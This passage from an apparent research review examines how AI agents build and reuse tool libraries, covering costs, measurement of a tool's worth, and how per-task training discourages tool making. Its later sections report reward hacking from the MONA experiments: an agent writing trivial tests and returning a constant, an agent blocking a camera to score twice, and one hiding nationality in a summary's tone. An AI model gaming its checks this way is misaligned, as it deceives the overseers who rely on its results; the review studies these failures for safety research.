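The choice is clear when an agent knows that a thousand questions are coming, but it rarely has such a forecast. It can still estimate the expected number of uses. If a type of question has a one-in-five chance of coming up 50 more times and otherwise never returns, the expected number is ten. That is above the break-even point of seven, so building the tool is worthwhile on average, even though it goes unused four times out of five.

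These probabilities are hard to estimate. *Activity Frames* (2026) points out that published cost figures cover only tasks that an agent was given and completed, but the calculation depends on how often a person's real work repeats. Agents also write a lot of code that they run only once. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 executable files while working on a benchmark of computer tasks, and it ran 192 of them at least twice. The agent probably never meant to reuse many of the others.

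An agent can also wait to build a tool instead of forecasting how often it will be used. Computer scientists study this choice as the ski-rental problem: how long to rent skis before buying a pair. In the LATM example, the agent would send the first six questions of a type to GPT-4, at a cost of 90c, and make the tool only if a seventh arrives. If six or fewer arrive, this is the cheapest option. If exactly seven arrive, the agent spends 181c, when building at the start would have cost 97c. The ratio between these two costs falls as more questions arrive, so the agent never spends twice as much as it would have if it had known the number in advance. LATM does something close to this in a mixed stream, because it needs six solved questions before it can make and check a tool.

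Waiting also gives the agent more examples to work from, and a tool made too early may fit only the current case. When GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to write the harder LATM tools, it failed every time, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, a skill for controlling a heating and cooling system came from a single successful run and copied a calibration procedure that suited that run's conditions. The agent's success rate on the task fell from 80% without the skill to 20% with it.

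### Making cost and running cost

A developer often pays once to make tools but every day to use them, so a single total can hide the figure that matters. Wang, Cheng and colleagues compared three methods on the same maths and table problems, counting the extra tokens each used per test question. CREATOR writes new tools for each question, CRAFT builds a set in advance, and TroVE makes reusable tools while it answers.

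| Method and problems | Tokens for making in advance | Tokens while answering | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATOR, maths | 0 | 5,114 | 4.5 |
| CRAFT, maths | 4,127 | 4,099 | 13.2 |
| TroVE, maths | 0 | 1,825 | 21.0 |
| CREATOR, tables | 0 | 6,828 | 0.0 |
| CRAFT, tables | 2,751 | 5,018 | 17.2 |
| TroVE, tables | 0 | 1,359 | 12.0 |

TroVE uses the least compute whether or not tool making is counted. CRAFT uses more than CREATOR in total but less once the tools exist. Excluding training changes the rankings much more among methods that train a model to use existing tools. Toolformer needed far less training than API-Bank and ToolAlpaca but adds tokens to every question, which the other two do not. The survey attributes this reversal mainly to differences in the baselines.

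Making the tools used less than 1% of LATM's extra tokens, because each tool served 240 questions. The rest, about 4,700 tokens per question, are probably mostly the packaged function and its examples, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rereads for every question. A GPT-3.5 Turbo call therefore costs more with the tool than without it, and the true break-even count is somewhat higher than seven.

The table's figures for tool making depend on the size of the benchmark, because the survey divides the tokens used to make the tools by the number of test questions. CRAFT uses 1,015 fewer tokens per maths question than CREATOR while answering, but it uses 4,127 per question to make its tools. Its total would fall below CREATOR's if the same tools served a little over four times as many maths questions. For table questions, about one and a half times as many would be enough. This assumes that the tools work as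 well on the new questions as on the old ones.

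## Measuring what an agent-made tool is worth

The break-even count needs an estimate of how much a tool will help on later tasks. Token savings are fairly easy to record, but many tools are useful mainly because the agent completes more tasks with them, and that benefit is harder to measure. A tool's *worth* is the difference between how well the agent does on its future tasks with the tool available and how well it does without it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, writes this difference as

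τ = E[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)]

Here x is one of the tasks the agent will face, μ₁(x) is the agent's average result over many runs of that task with the tool available, μ₀(x) is the average without it, and E is the mean over all the tasks. The mean includes tasks on which the agent never calls the tool. The tool can still affect results on those tasks, because its name and description are in the context window and may change what the model does.

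Suppose an agent calls one function in 40 of its next 100 tasks, and the function raises its success rate on those tasks from 69% to 70%. That adds 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 solved tasks. The agent calls a second function in only five tasks, but the function raises its success rate on them from 20% to 80%, which adds three solved tasks. The first function is used eight times as often but adds less than a seventh as many solved tasks.

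The first function's benefit is also much harder to detect. A researcher would need about 17,000 runs of such tasks with the function, and as many without it, to separate 70% from 69% by two standard errors. For the second function, a few runs of each kind would be enough. The number of runs required helps explain why papers often report something easier to count.

### Four numbers that are easier to get

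A 2024 survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues found only one system whose developers had measured reuse, and they measured it by the size of the library. That system, TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), answers a stream of questions about maths, tables and images by writing Python programs. For each question, the model writes five solutions that import functions from the library, five that create a new function, and five that do neither. TroVE runs all 15, takes the most common answer, and picks the solution that reaches it with the fewest operations. If that solution created a function, TroVE adds it to the library.

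Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times, where n is the number of questions so far. This threshold is between one and two from the 100th question to the 10,000th, so in most of the experiments a function had to be used at least twice to be kept. The table shows the percentage of questions that CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, answered correctly, with the number of functions in brackets.

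| Questions | No new functions | New functions for each question | TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems with tables | 43 | 36 (3,175) | 47 (10) |
| Wikipedia tables | 20 | 17 (537) | 21 (11) |
| Tables with nested headers | 9 | 12 (31) | 18 (5) |
| Images | 37 | 16 (395) | 44 (7) |

The smaller libraries go with better answers here, and Wang, Neubig and Fried suggest that thousands of functions confused the model. But in the middle column the model worked on each question separately and never saw the functions it had written for the others, so library size can't have been the cause. In other comparisons, accuracy varied little with library size. On the image questions, with GPT-4, TroVE scored 44% with eight functions and CRAFT 45% with 525. Trimming shrank TroVE's libraries by 74% to 90% and changed accuracy only slightly.

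A small library can make solutions quicker and easier for people to check, which accuracy scores don't measure. Six people checked solutions to questions about Wikipedia tables. They took 17.5 seconds per solution and judged 87% correctly when the solutions used TroVE's functions, compared with 25.5 seconds and 77% for plain Python. The accuracy figures reported for TroVE's solutions are probably a little high because they come from the best of five runs.

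The second number that is easy to measure is how often agents use the library. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a system that builds benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents, reports a reuse rate of 91.6%, because 263 of the 287 skill uses in its seven construction runs were reuses. The rate would be the same if every one of those skills had made the result worse. A tool's worth is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the gain per use, and a count supplies only the first factor. The agents that Mak and colleagues tested reused up to 100% of their own tools without a detectable gain in score. TroVE's trimming rule also counts uses without measuring gain, so it deletes a function that solved one very hard question and keeps one that replaced a simple line of code twice.

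The success rate on tasks where the agent calls a tool seems closer to what matters, but it can mislead because the agent chooses those tasks, and they may be easier or harder than the rest. Suppose the agent succeeds on 85% of the 95 tasks where it doesn't call the second function above. Its success rate with the function is 80%, so the function seems to lower success by five points even though it solved three extra tasks. If the first function's 40 tasks are easy and the agent succeeds on only half of the other 60, that function seems to add 20 points even though it is nearly useless.

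Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, found the same problem in real models. They gave 17 models a search function over nine written coding skills and ran each of 80 programming tasks with and without it. In one sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 did 31.6 points better on the tasks where it fetched skills than on the others, but 9.1 points worse on those same tasks than it had without the search function. Across three samples of tasks, the two comparisons had opposite signs in 14 of 39 cases. They also had opposite signs for three of 13 models on a second coding benchmark, where the skills looked harmful but the paired runs suggested that they had helped.

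The last easy measure is the number of steps or tokens saved. Step counts and success rates don't always improve together, as Li and colleagues found on WebArena. With Qwen3-4B, Agent Workflow Memory cut the average from 6.3 steps to 5.7 but slightly lowered the success rate. With GPT-4.1, CER, a method that retrieves past experiences, raised the average from 6.0 steps to 6.4 and the success rate by 5.8 points. An agent that gives up early also takes few steps. Stored functions lower the count almost automatically, because one call counts as a single step even if it performs a dozen clicks. For this reason, Zhang recommends also reporting the work done inside the call.

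### The same agent with an empty library

The most direct way to measure a library's worth is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without it. Cho and Park do this, but their main measure keeps only the tasks on which the agent fetched a skill. Zhang shows that this can mislead. In his example, the library has no effect and every run succeeds with probability one half. The agent calls the library only in runs that are going well, and all of those runs succeed. Separate runs without the library succeed half the time, so the library appears to add 50 percentage points.

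The bias can also run the other way if the agent searches for help when it is already struggling. This may have affected Cho and Park's results. DeepSeek-V3.2's apparent loss was 15.9 points with the real skills, 15.1 with irrelevant ones, and 10.2 with meaningless filler text. Any fetched text may distract the model, or the model may have searched in runs that were likely to fail anyway. Cho and Park use the same random seed for both runs, which may cancel part of the bias, but they say the measure is not an unbiased causal effect. Averaging over all the tasks avoids the problem because the agent's behaviour during a run no longer decides whether the run counts.

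Researchers also need several runs per task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) uses three per condition, averages them within each task and then averages across tasks. This works for measuring the overall difference but not for counting the tasks that a library harms. Zhang calculates that if a library has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time on every task, three runs with it and three without will make 34% of tasks look worse with the library. Adding tasks makes this figure more stable but does not correct it. Zhang suggests putting a confidence interval on each task's difference and reporting how many tasks are clearly worse and how many might be.

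The comparison also depends on how much computation the agent without a library is allowed. Zhang describes an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues in which a plain web agent had 15 steps instead of 10 and received a shortened version of each page. Many of the gains from added skills and similar methods then disappeared. A developer deciding whether to switch a library on can include its extra computation in the comparison, but has to give the plain agent a similar amount to claim that the library uses computation efficiently.

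### Withholding one skill at a time

Running the agent with an empty library for comparison measures the worth of the whole collection, but a maintainer also needs to know which skills to keep. Removing each skill in turn from a library of 100 would take 100 comparisons. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead withhold skills at random. They draw 12 random selections from the library, including each skill with probability 0.4, and run the agent with each selection on 15 development tasks. Each of the 180 runs provides evidence about every skill. A skill's score on a task is the success rate of the runs that included it minus the success rate of those that did not.

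One skill for GPT-5.1 on AppWorld instructed the agent to check that the names in a note matched its contacts before requesting money on Venmo. The skill scored +0.50 on a task about shared expenses, where names can be ambiguous, and −0.67 on a task that needed only one app. Its average over the 15 tasks was −0.03, so a maintainer who looked only at averages would have thought it harmless.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that the scores of over 90% of the 103 skills varied by more than 0.40 between their best and worst tasks. This is weak evidence, because a score on one task rests on about five runs with the skill and seven without, and its standard deviation can reach 0.29. Chance could produce a spread of 0.40 over 15 tasks even for a skill with no effect. The researchers acknowledge that 12 selections are too few to test individual skill-task pairs.

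Better evidence comes from using the scores to choose skills. On AppWorld's harder test set, GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of tasks with no skills and 49.9% with a library of unscored skills. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then reworked the library and, for each new task, hid the skills that had scored badly on similar development tasks, which raised the success rate to 66.4%. When they hid the highest-scoring skills instead, performance fell by 4.7 points, so the gain didn't come just from shortening the prompt. On the easier test set, hiding skills task by task added 7.5 points, while reworking the library added 2.0. Part of the total gain came from five handwritten templates that the researchers also added.

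*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that withholds skills from some attempts while a model is in training. The paper notes that a skill may score near zero either because it is bad or because the model can now do without it. To tell these apart, the system also records how often the model succeeds when it selects a skill but doesn't receive it. It gives older comparisons less weight because the model has changed since then.

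Estimates that take less compute may also be useful for sorting a library. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) scores skills using only their descriptions and the task instructions. To check the scores, the researchers split each library at the median score and reran the same tasks with each half separately, without letting the agent write anything new. For libraries of skills that covered whole tasks, the high-scoring half did better in all six comparisons.

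### Tasks and models the library has not met

A tool's worth depends on how much it helps with future tasks, so the tasks used to test a library should not be used to build it. *Held-out transfer* is the gain on these separate test tasks. Systems like TroVE and Agent Workflow Memory are scored on a stream of questions, where each function can help only with questions that come after it. However, the result averages these later questions with early ones, when the library is almost empty. Li and colleagues describe an offline alternative in which developers build the library from one set of tasks and test it on another.

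*SkillEvolBench* (2026) freezes the skill library after the learning stage. The agent first writes and revises skills on a set of learning tasks. It then uses the library, without changing it, on tasks that move a learned procedure to a new context, contain traps or combine several skills. The agent may also repeat the learning tasks with the finished library. *SkillEvolBench* reports these repeats separately, because doing better on them shows that the agent has recovered a known solution but is only weak evidence that it can solve new problems.

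Test tasks can also be too favourable to the library. *SkillCraft* (2026) argues that agents have little reason to reuse skills if a few basic calls are enough, so its tasks take many steps and repeat similar structures. Such tasks are suitable for testing whether agents can build and reuse skills, but they probably overstate how often agents could do so in ordinary work. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) generates thousands of tasks from the skills themselves, so each task is likely to suit its skill, and the results can't show how often a user would need that skill.

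*EconSkills* (2026) splits 360 web tasks, which use live economic data, by whether any skill in the library came from the same task family. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last figure in the middle column is derived from the other two in its row.

| Condition | Matching family (150 tasks) | No matching family (210 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 44.0 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
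| All 50 skills in the prompt | 18.0 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Five retrieved skills | 48.0 | 14.3 | 28.3 |

With five retrieved skills, the agent solved six more tasks in the matching families and five fewer in the others, for a net gain of one. If those differences are real, the library is worth having only when more than about 37% of future tasks have a matching skill. The experiment had a single run per task, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Putting all 50 skills in the prompt hurt performance by far too much for chance to explain.

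Testing a library on another benchmark is a harder test of its worth. *GRASP* (2026) trained libraries for the open model gpt-oss-120b on several benchmarks, three of them clinical, and froze them before testing them on other benchmarks. Skills from the second version of MedAgentBench raised the success rate on the first from 40.6% to 51.6%. On FHIR-AgentBench, the model completed 51.5% of tasks without skills and 58.2% with skills learned there. Every library from another benchmark lowered the rate, to between 45.7% and 48.3%. Two of those libraries also came from clinical tasks, so a shared subject wasn't enough for the skills to carry over.

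Researchers can also test a library by giving it to a different model. In *OpenSkill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills by three methods, and four weaker models used them unchanged. Skills from two of the methods helped, but those from the third, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did with no skills. *SkillGen* made 120 comparisons in which one model used a skill that another had produced. The skill did no harm in 70% of them and added more than five points in 42%. The 42% figure is more informative, because the 70% includes skills that the system had already rejected and replaced with entries that do nothing. The strongest agents didn't always produce the best skills. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the best skills on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model.

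Testing a skill with a weaker model shows whether it is useful beyond its maker's own habits, but can overstate its worth to the maker, which may have been able to do the job anyway. In the experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, skills added 10.8 points for GPT-4o on AppWorld's harder test set but only 4.3 for GPT-5.4, which completed 81.1% of the tasks without them. A skill library's worth therefore has to be measured again when the model changes, because the library may lose value even if its contents stay the same.

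### How a library does harm

An agent with more skills to choose from may overlook the one it needs. *Skill-Use* (2026) installed 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills and found that performance fell mainly between one and ten. In most failures, the model called no skill. It rarely chose the wrong one, and those errors mainly involved skills with broad, overlapping descriptions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites a controlled experiment with larger libraries, in which models chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. Grouping the skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline.

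Whether an agent chooses the right skill isn't a reliable measure of the skill's worth either. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents often failed with the right skill because they ran out of time or lacked software the task needed, and that a related skill could sometimes help in its place.

Skills that an agent reads can distract it from the task. In one AppWorld task, GPT-5.1 had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a particular countertop. It missed the size limit without skills and failed again with the full library, which included a rule about checking Spotify playback. It bought a suitable grinder after Wang, Zhou and colleagues hid that rule and one other. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) uses similar comparisons on software projects to trace failures and extra costs to loaded skills.

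A wrong skill can harm later tasks that reuse it. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark in which agents discover and revise skills over a long series of tasks, found that mistakes in early skills could lower performance for a long time. Small libraries that the agents kept revising worked better than large collections of separate entries.

Even a correct skill can become wrong when the software it describes changes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes Repo2Skill-Evo, a benchmark of 105 software releases, each of which made some existing skills out of date. The best of six agents achieved an F1 score of only 69.7% at updating those skills, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken updates. Testing a skill when it is saved can't catch this failure, and neither can counting how often it is used, since agents may keep calling a skill after it stops working.

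## Why scoring each task alone under-rewards tool making

An agent can stop adding to its skill library even when the library would raise its total score. The argument that per-task scoring causes this has four premises.

1. Writing a general tool costs something in the present task.
2. Most of the benefit comes in other tasks.
3. Training credits an action only with the reward of the task in which the agent took it.
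4. Nothing else pushes the agent towards making tools.

If all four premises are true, training makes tool making rarer, no matter how much it would help on later tasks. The third is true by definition under per-task scoring, although developers can add rewards or forms of selection that work around it. The other three are true of only some tools and agents.

### A tool that costs 0.05 and returns 0.09

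Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, and normally succeeds 60% of the time. During one task, it could write a general function and save it. The extra work uses up turns and may introduce a bug, so its chance of success on that task falls to 55%, which lowers its expected reward by 0.05. The function then raises its chance of success on each of three later tasks from 60% to 63%, a total gain of 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. Over the four tasks, the expected number of successes rises by 0.04, from 2.40 to 2.44.

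Per-task training compares only the average reward of 0.55 with the function and 0.60 without it. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group. If the agent writes the function in a share s of its attempts, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.05s. Attempts that include the function then have an expected advantage of −0.05(1 − s), and the others have +0.05s. If half the attempts include it, these are −0.025 and +0.025. The first is negative and the second positive for every s between 0 and 1, so on average training keeps lowering the share.

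Rewards from later tasks don't correct this. If all eight attempts at a later task start with the function in the library, each has a 63% chance of success. The group's average reward also rises to 0.63, so subtracting it from each attempt's reward cancels the gain. Even without the subtraction, the extra reward would go to actions in the later task, not to writing the function, which the agent did before that task began.

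But some of the eight attempts may call the function while others ignore it. Those that call it succeed more often, so training reinforces calling it. Per-task scoring can therefore teach an agent to use a library while discouraging it from building one.

The pressure in this example is weak. A researcher would need about 780 attempts of each kind to separate 55% from 60% by two standard errors. Small disadvantages add up over a long training run, but a short run might leave the habit largely intact.

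### When the cost or the delay disappears

General code sometimes takes no more work to write than specific code. A Minecraft function that takes the number of fish as an argument needn't be any longer than one with the number five written into it. When generality takes no extra work, per-task training has no average effect on the choice between them, and the agent tends to keep doing whatever it did before.

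David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar point about a different behaviour in an interview with Filan (2025). He said that if training rewards two behaviours equally, nothing pushes the model away from the one it already prefers. Filan replied that the worse behaviour might also be the shortest and simplest, so the model might start out preferring it. The same worry applies to tools, because one-off code is often the simplest thing that works.

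Developers can also accidentally penalize a choice that would otherwise not reduce the reward. In a coding experiment in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deducted 0.002 from the reward for each character of code to discourage long solutions. At that rate, adding 25 characters for an argument and a check on its value lowers the reward by 0.05, as much as the tool does in the example.

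The second premise fails when a task is long enough for the tool to save more within it than the tool took to make. For example, if a single task contained 20 of the LATM questions, well past the break-even count of about seven, per-task training would reinforce writing the function, provided that the reward reflected the saving. Longer tasks should therefore make tool making more common without any change to the scoring. But the function only has to be general enough for the rest of that task. A login function with Jay's address written into it would work for every later step of Jay's task but fail for the next user.

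### Habits, instructions and direct rewards

Before this training, language models have already learnt from a great deal of code in which programmers named their functions, gave them arguments and reused them. In a blog post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note that a model can plan without any training in planning, by imitating patterns that human planners left in text. A model could likewise keep writing reusable functions by imitating human code, even if scoring each task alone gives it little reward for doing so.

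A strong habit of writing tools also fades slowly at first. If the agent writes a reusable function in 99% of its attempts, then in 92% of groups of eight, every attempt includes one, and training cannot compare attempts with and without one. Developers often also penalise a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, which slows the loss further. If an agent writes a reusable function in only 1% of attempts, 92% of groups contain no example, so even a reward that counted later tasks would seldom reinforce tool making.

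These habits may not last. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* that agents trained with reinforcement learning often pick up brittle shortcuts specific to one task. They added a penalty for successful behaviour that does not break down into a small set of reusable patterns, which improved success rates on three benchmarks compared with plain GRPO. This suggests that agents trained on the ordinary reward had not learned some useful reuse, although the study concerns patterns in an agent's actions more than functions saved in a library. Measuring the quality of an agent's code before and after training would test more directly whether the habits last.

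Instructions in the prompt can also push a model to make tools, and systems such as Voyager relied on them. They work best after training has finished. During training, if following an instruction lowers the reward by 0.05, the model is trained not to follow it. In an extreme case, Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that called the model a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution, because they wanted a weak starting point that training could improve. The reward favoured working code, and after about 500 training steps one of the two agents they trained was writing competent solutions despite the prompt. The difference in reward between working and broken code is large compared with 0.05, so training would probably weaken an instruction to write reusable functions much more slowly.

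Developers can also reward tool making directly. SMITH, the method in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), trains one model on two kinds of task. In a build task, the model sees four questions with their answers and writes a Python function with a short formal description of its inputs. The reward depends on whether the description is correct and the function runs accurately. In a use task, the model sees only the description and calls the function to answer a new question. Because building a tool is itself a task, the model is rewarded for it within that task. This teaches the model to make a good tool when asked, which is a different skill from noticing, halfway through a customer's order, that a tool would be worth making.

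### Selection outside the training loop

Training usually produces several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and developers choose one by its test score. If the test runs several tasks in a row and keeps the tool library between them, a checkpoint that spends effort making tools can score highest. The choice then favours tool making, even though the training reward discouraged it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this kind of selection can lengthen an agent's horizon without changing the reward. They studied learning systems that change the data they later receive, such as a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict. They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *hidden* if the learner acts as though the incentive didn't exist, and *revealed* if the learner would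 pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is hard to learn. In these terms, an incentive to make a tool is present whenever the tool would raise the total score, and per-task training hides it.

One test of this used a very small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous choice.

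| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it has the same structure as making a tool. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. When the learning algorithm had a discount rate of zero, so that it counted only the present reward, the agents almost always learned to defect.

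Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. They judged each learner only by its reward at the last step before the replacement. Agents in large populations with frequent replacement now often cooperated. A learner that starts to defect gains once, but then plays against its own defection and scores less than the cooperators, so selection tends to remove it. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that cooperates, which selection can then spread.

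Even without outer selection, a Q-learning agent settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had set up its starting conditions to make this possible. Its previous choice usually matched its current one, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from past cooperation. GRPO largely avoids this confusion if all the attempts in a group start with the same library.

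Krueger and colleagues treated long-horizon behaviour as a fault and tried to remove it with *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next. In the game, this brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most settings. Doing the same for tool making would be a mistake. If a developer runs population-based training and lets competing versions of an agent share a library, each version's tools help its rivals as much as itself, so selection no longer favours the version that made them. Emptying the library before every test task also removes the tool maker's advantage.

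These agents had a single adjustable parameter, and developers can't copy and replace large language models nearly as freely, so selection among a few checkpoints is much weaker. In the earlier example, the version that makes the tool completes an average of 61% of the four tasks, compared with 60% for the other. Telling them apart by two standard errors would take about 4,800 runs of the four-task sequence for each version, or some 19,000 tasks, and AppWorld has only 750. A test of ordinary size would choose between them more or less at random. Selection also can't bring back tool making if every checkpoint has already lost it.

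A design that builds reusable skills can show a large gain when developers compare whole systems over a long series of tasks and keep the library throughout, as in the tests of Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory. These comparisons help developers choose prompts and harnesses, but they don't train the model.

### Which tools go unmade

Per-task training encourages an agent to make a tool if the tool's gain within the same task exceeds the reward lost by making it. But the tool is worth making if its total gain across all tasks exceeds that loss. The two tests give different results for only some tools, as these invented cases show (in units of expected reward).

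| Tool | Cost now | Gain in this task | Gain in later tasks | Total | Effect of per-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only in three later tasks | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.04 | Discourages it |
| Also reused within this task | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | +0.12 | Encourages it |
| General at no extra cost | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | +0.09 | None |
| Never needed again | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | Discourages it |
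| Helps now, misleads the agent later | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.06 | Encourages it |

Scoring each task alone therefore under-rewards only tools that take more effort to make than they save within the task but would save more across tasks, as in the first row, and extra generality that takes effort now and helps only later. The agent can still learn to call tools that people or other programs supply, and to write functions that a long task needs repeatedly. It also loses nothing by skipping a tool that nobody will use again. The last row shows a different error, where training encourages the agent to fill its library with things that make later tasks harder.

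How much an agent loses by never learning to make tools depends on how repetitive its tasks are and how capable it is without tools. It would lose little on the office tasks that Mak and colleagues used, where stored tools didn't measurably help, but a great deal on repetitive work with expensive steps, such as the questions in LATM.

### The agent, its training and its test

Researchers use "myopic" to describe agents, training and tests, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. An agent is myopic if it ignores later tasks when it decides what to do. Training is myopic if it doesn't reward actions for their effects on later tasks, and a test is myopic if it can't measure those effects.

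A model trained myopically, on one task at a time, may still write a reusable function because the user has said that similar jobs are coming. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later, uses *incentivized episode* for the stretch of time over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. A model has a *beyond-episode goal* if it cares about what happens after that. The report is about dangerous goals, but wanting next week's tasks to go smoothly also fits the definition. The incentivised episode may also differ from the one that seems natural. When Wang, Yan and colleagues train on pairs of tasks, for instance, each task has its own check and looks like a separate episode, but the pressure to write useful skills covers both.

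An agent trained on long chains of tasks might also write tools from habit, without considering future tasks. And a test that starts each task with an empty library measures only how much tools help or hinder the agent within that task. A developer who sees no benefit from tool making on such a test can't tell whether the agent lacks a reason to make tools, training discourages them, or the test misses their later benefits. If the agent lacks a reason, an instruction to make tools may be enough. If training discourages tools, the instruction may become less effective as training continues. If only the test is at fault, the agent may need no change.

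### Why some researchers want short horizons

Crediting an agent for later rewards can also reinforce *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues are most worried about multi-step hacks, because an early step can interfere with how people or programs judge the later ones, and a long plan can reach situations that no supervisor understands. A skill library could carry such hacks from one task to another, since an agent credited for later rewards could gain by saving a function that fools the checks on future tasks, as well as by saving a useful one.

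Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step i to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and γ a discount between 0 and 1. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The immediate reward is rᴵ, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person, a model or a fixed rule, but must not base the score on what happens next. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer scores well beforehand.

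In the test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to solve it. A second, fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus the length penalty. Writing easy tests was therefore an investment, because it made the reward for the code easier to earn.

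When asked to sort a list, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it repeated one test and returned a constant. It earned a higher measured reward than the agent trained with MONA but did worse on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent sorted the list. Both agents were trained with the same ratings and rewards, and the only difference was whether credit from the second step flowed back to the first.

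Part of the MONA agent's success may come from the rater. Filan asked why an agent with no stake in the second step wouldn't write easy tests anyway. Lindner said that the rater probably gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions covered only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason. The team hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone. Removing credit for the future only removed the incentive to write bad tests, so the agent seems to have needed the rater's scores as an incentive to write good ones. An agent scored on each task alone would need a similar incentive to make tools.

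An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose reward hacking developers can still usually detect and fix. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also acknowledges the loss in performance and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer to each test.

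The loss is smaller if the overseer is good at forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an action's true future value under the best possible policy, the agent trained this way is optimal. In the earlier example, writing the tool lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.55. An overseer who correctly forecasts a later gain of 0.09 raises the score for writing it to 0.64, and any forecast above 0.05 is enough to make writing the tool score higher than not writing it. Tool making may suit this approach fairly well, because an experienced programmer can often see that a function will be useful again, which is much easier than judging Move 37. A developer could treat a whole task as one step, score it as usual, and add approval for the tools the agent saves.

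It is harder to build a working overseer than to assume a perfect one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the original environments, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, agents trained with perfect approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time, while those given ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time. With approval from a model that had learnt to predict good behaviour, Heath's best agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems likely, since that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

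It would be easier to wait and reward the agent based on whether later tasks use the tool. Wang, Yan and colleagues do roughly this and compare it directly with other reward designs. Under MONA, this would count as approval based on outcomes, which can bring the hacking back. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, and approved each summary according to the decision that a fixed model made from it. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. A reward for reuse could have a similar weakness if a later task's check is easy to fool, because the agent would earn credit for any saved function that helped it pass.

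## Whether training on tests wears down abstraction and maintainability in code

A coding agent that works on one project for months builds on its own earlier code, much as an agent with a skill library reuses its tools. With each change it can write something general, like `spotify_login`, or only what the current task needs. *Abstraction* means keeping a piece of logic in one place behind a name, so the rest of the program can use it without repeating the details. *Maintainability* is how easily a person or an agent can understand the code and change it later. Abstraction usually improves maintainability, since changing a rule kept in one function takes one edit instead of one for every copy. But a general function written for cases that never arise makes the code harder to maintain, because later readers have more to understand.

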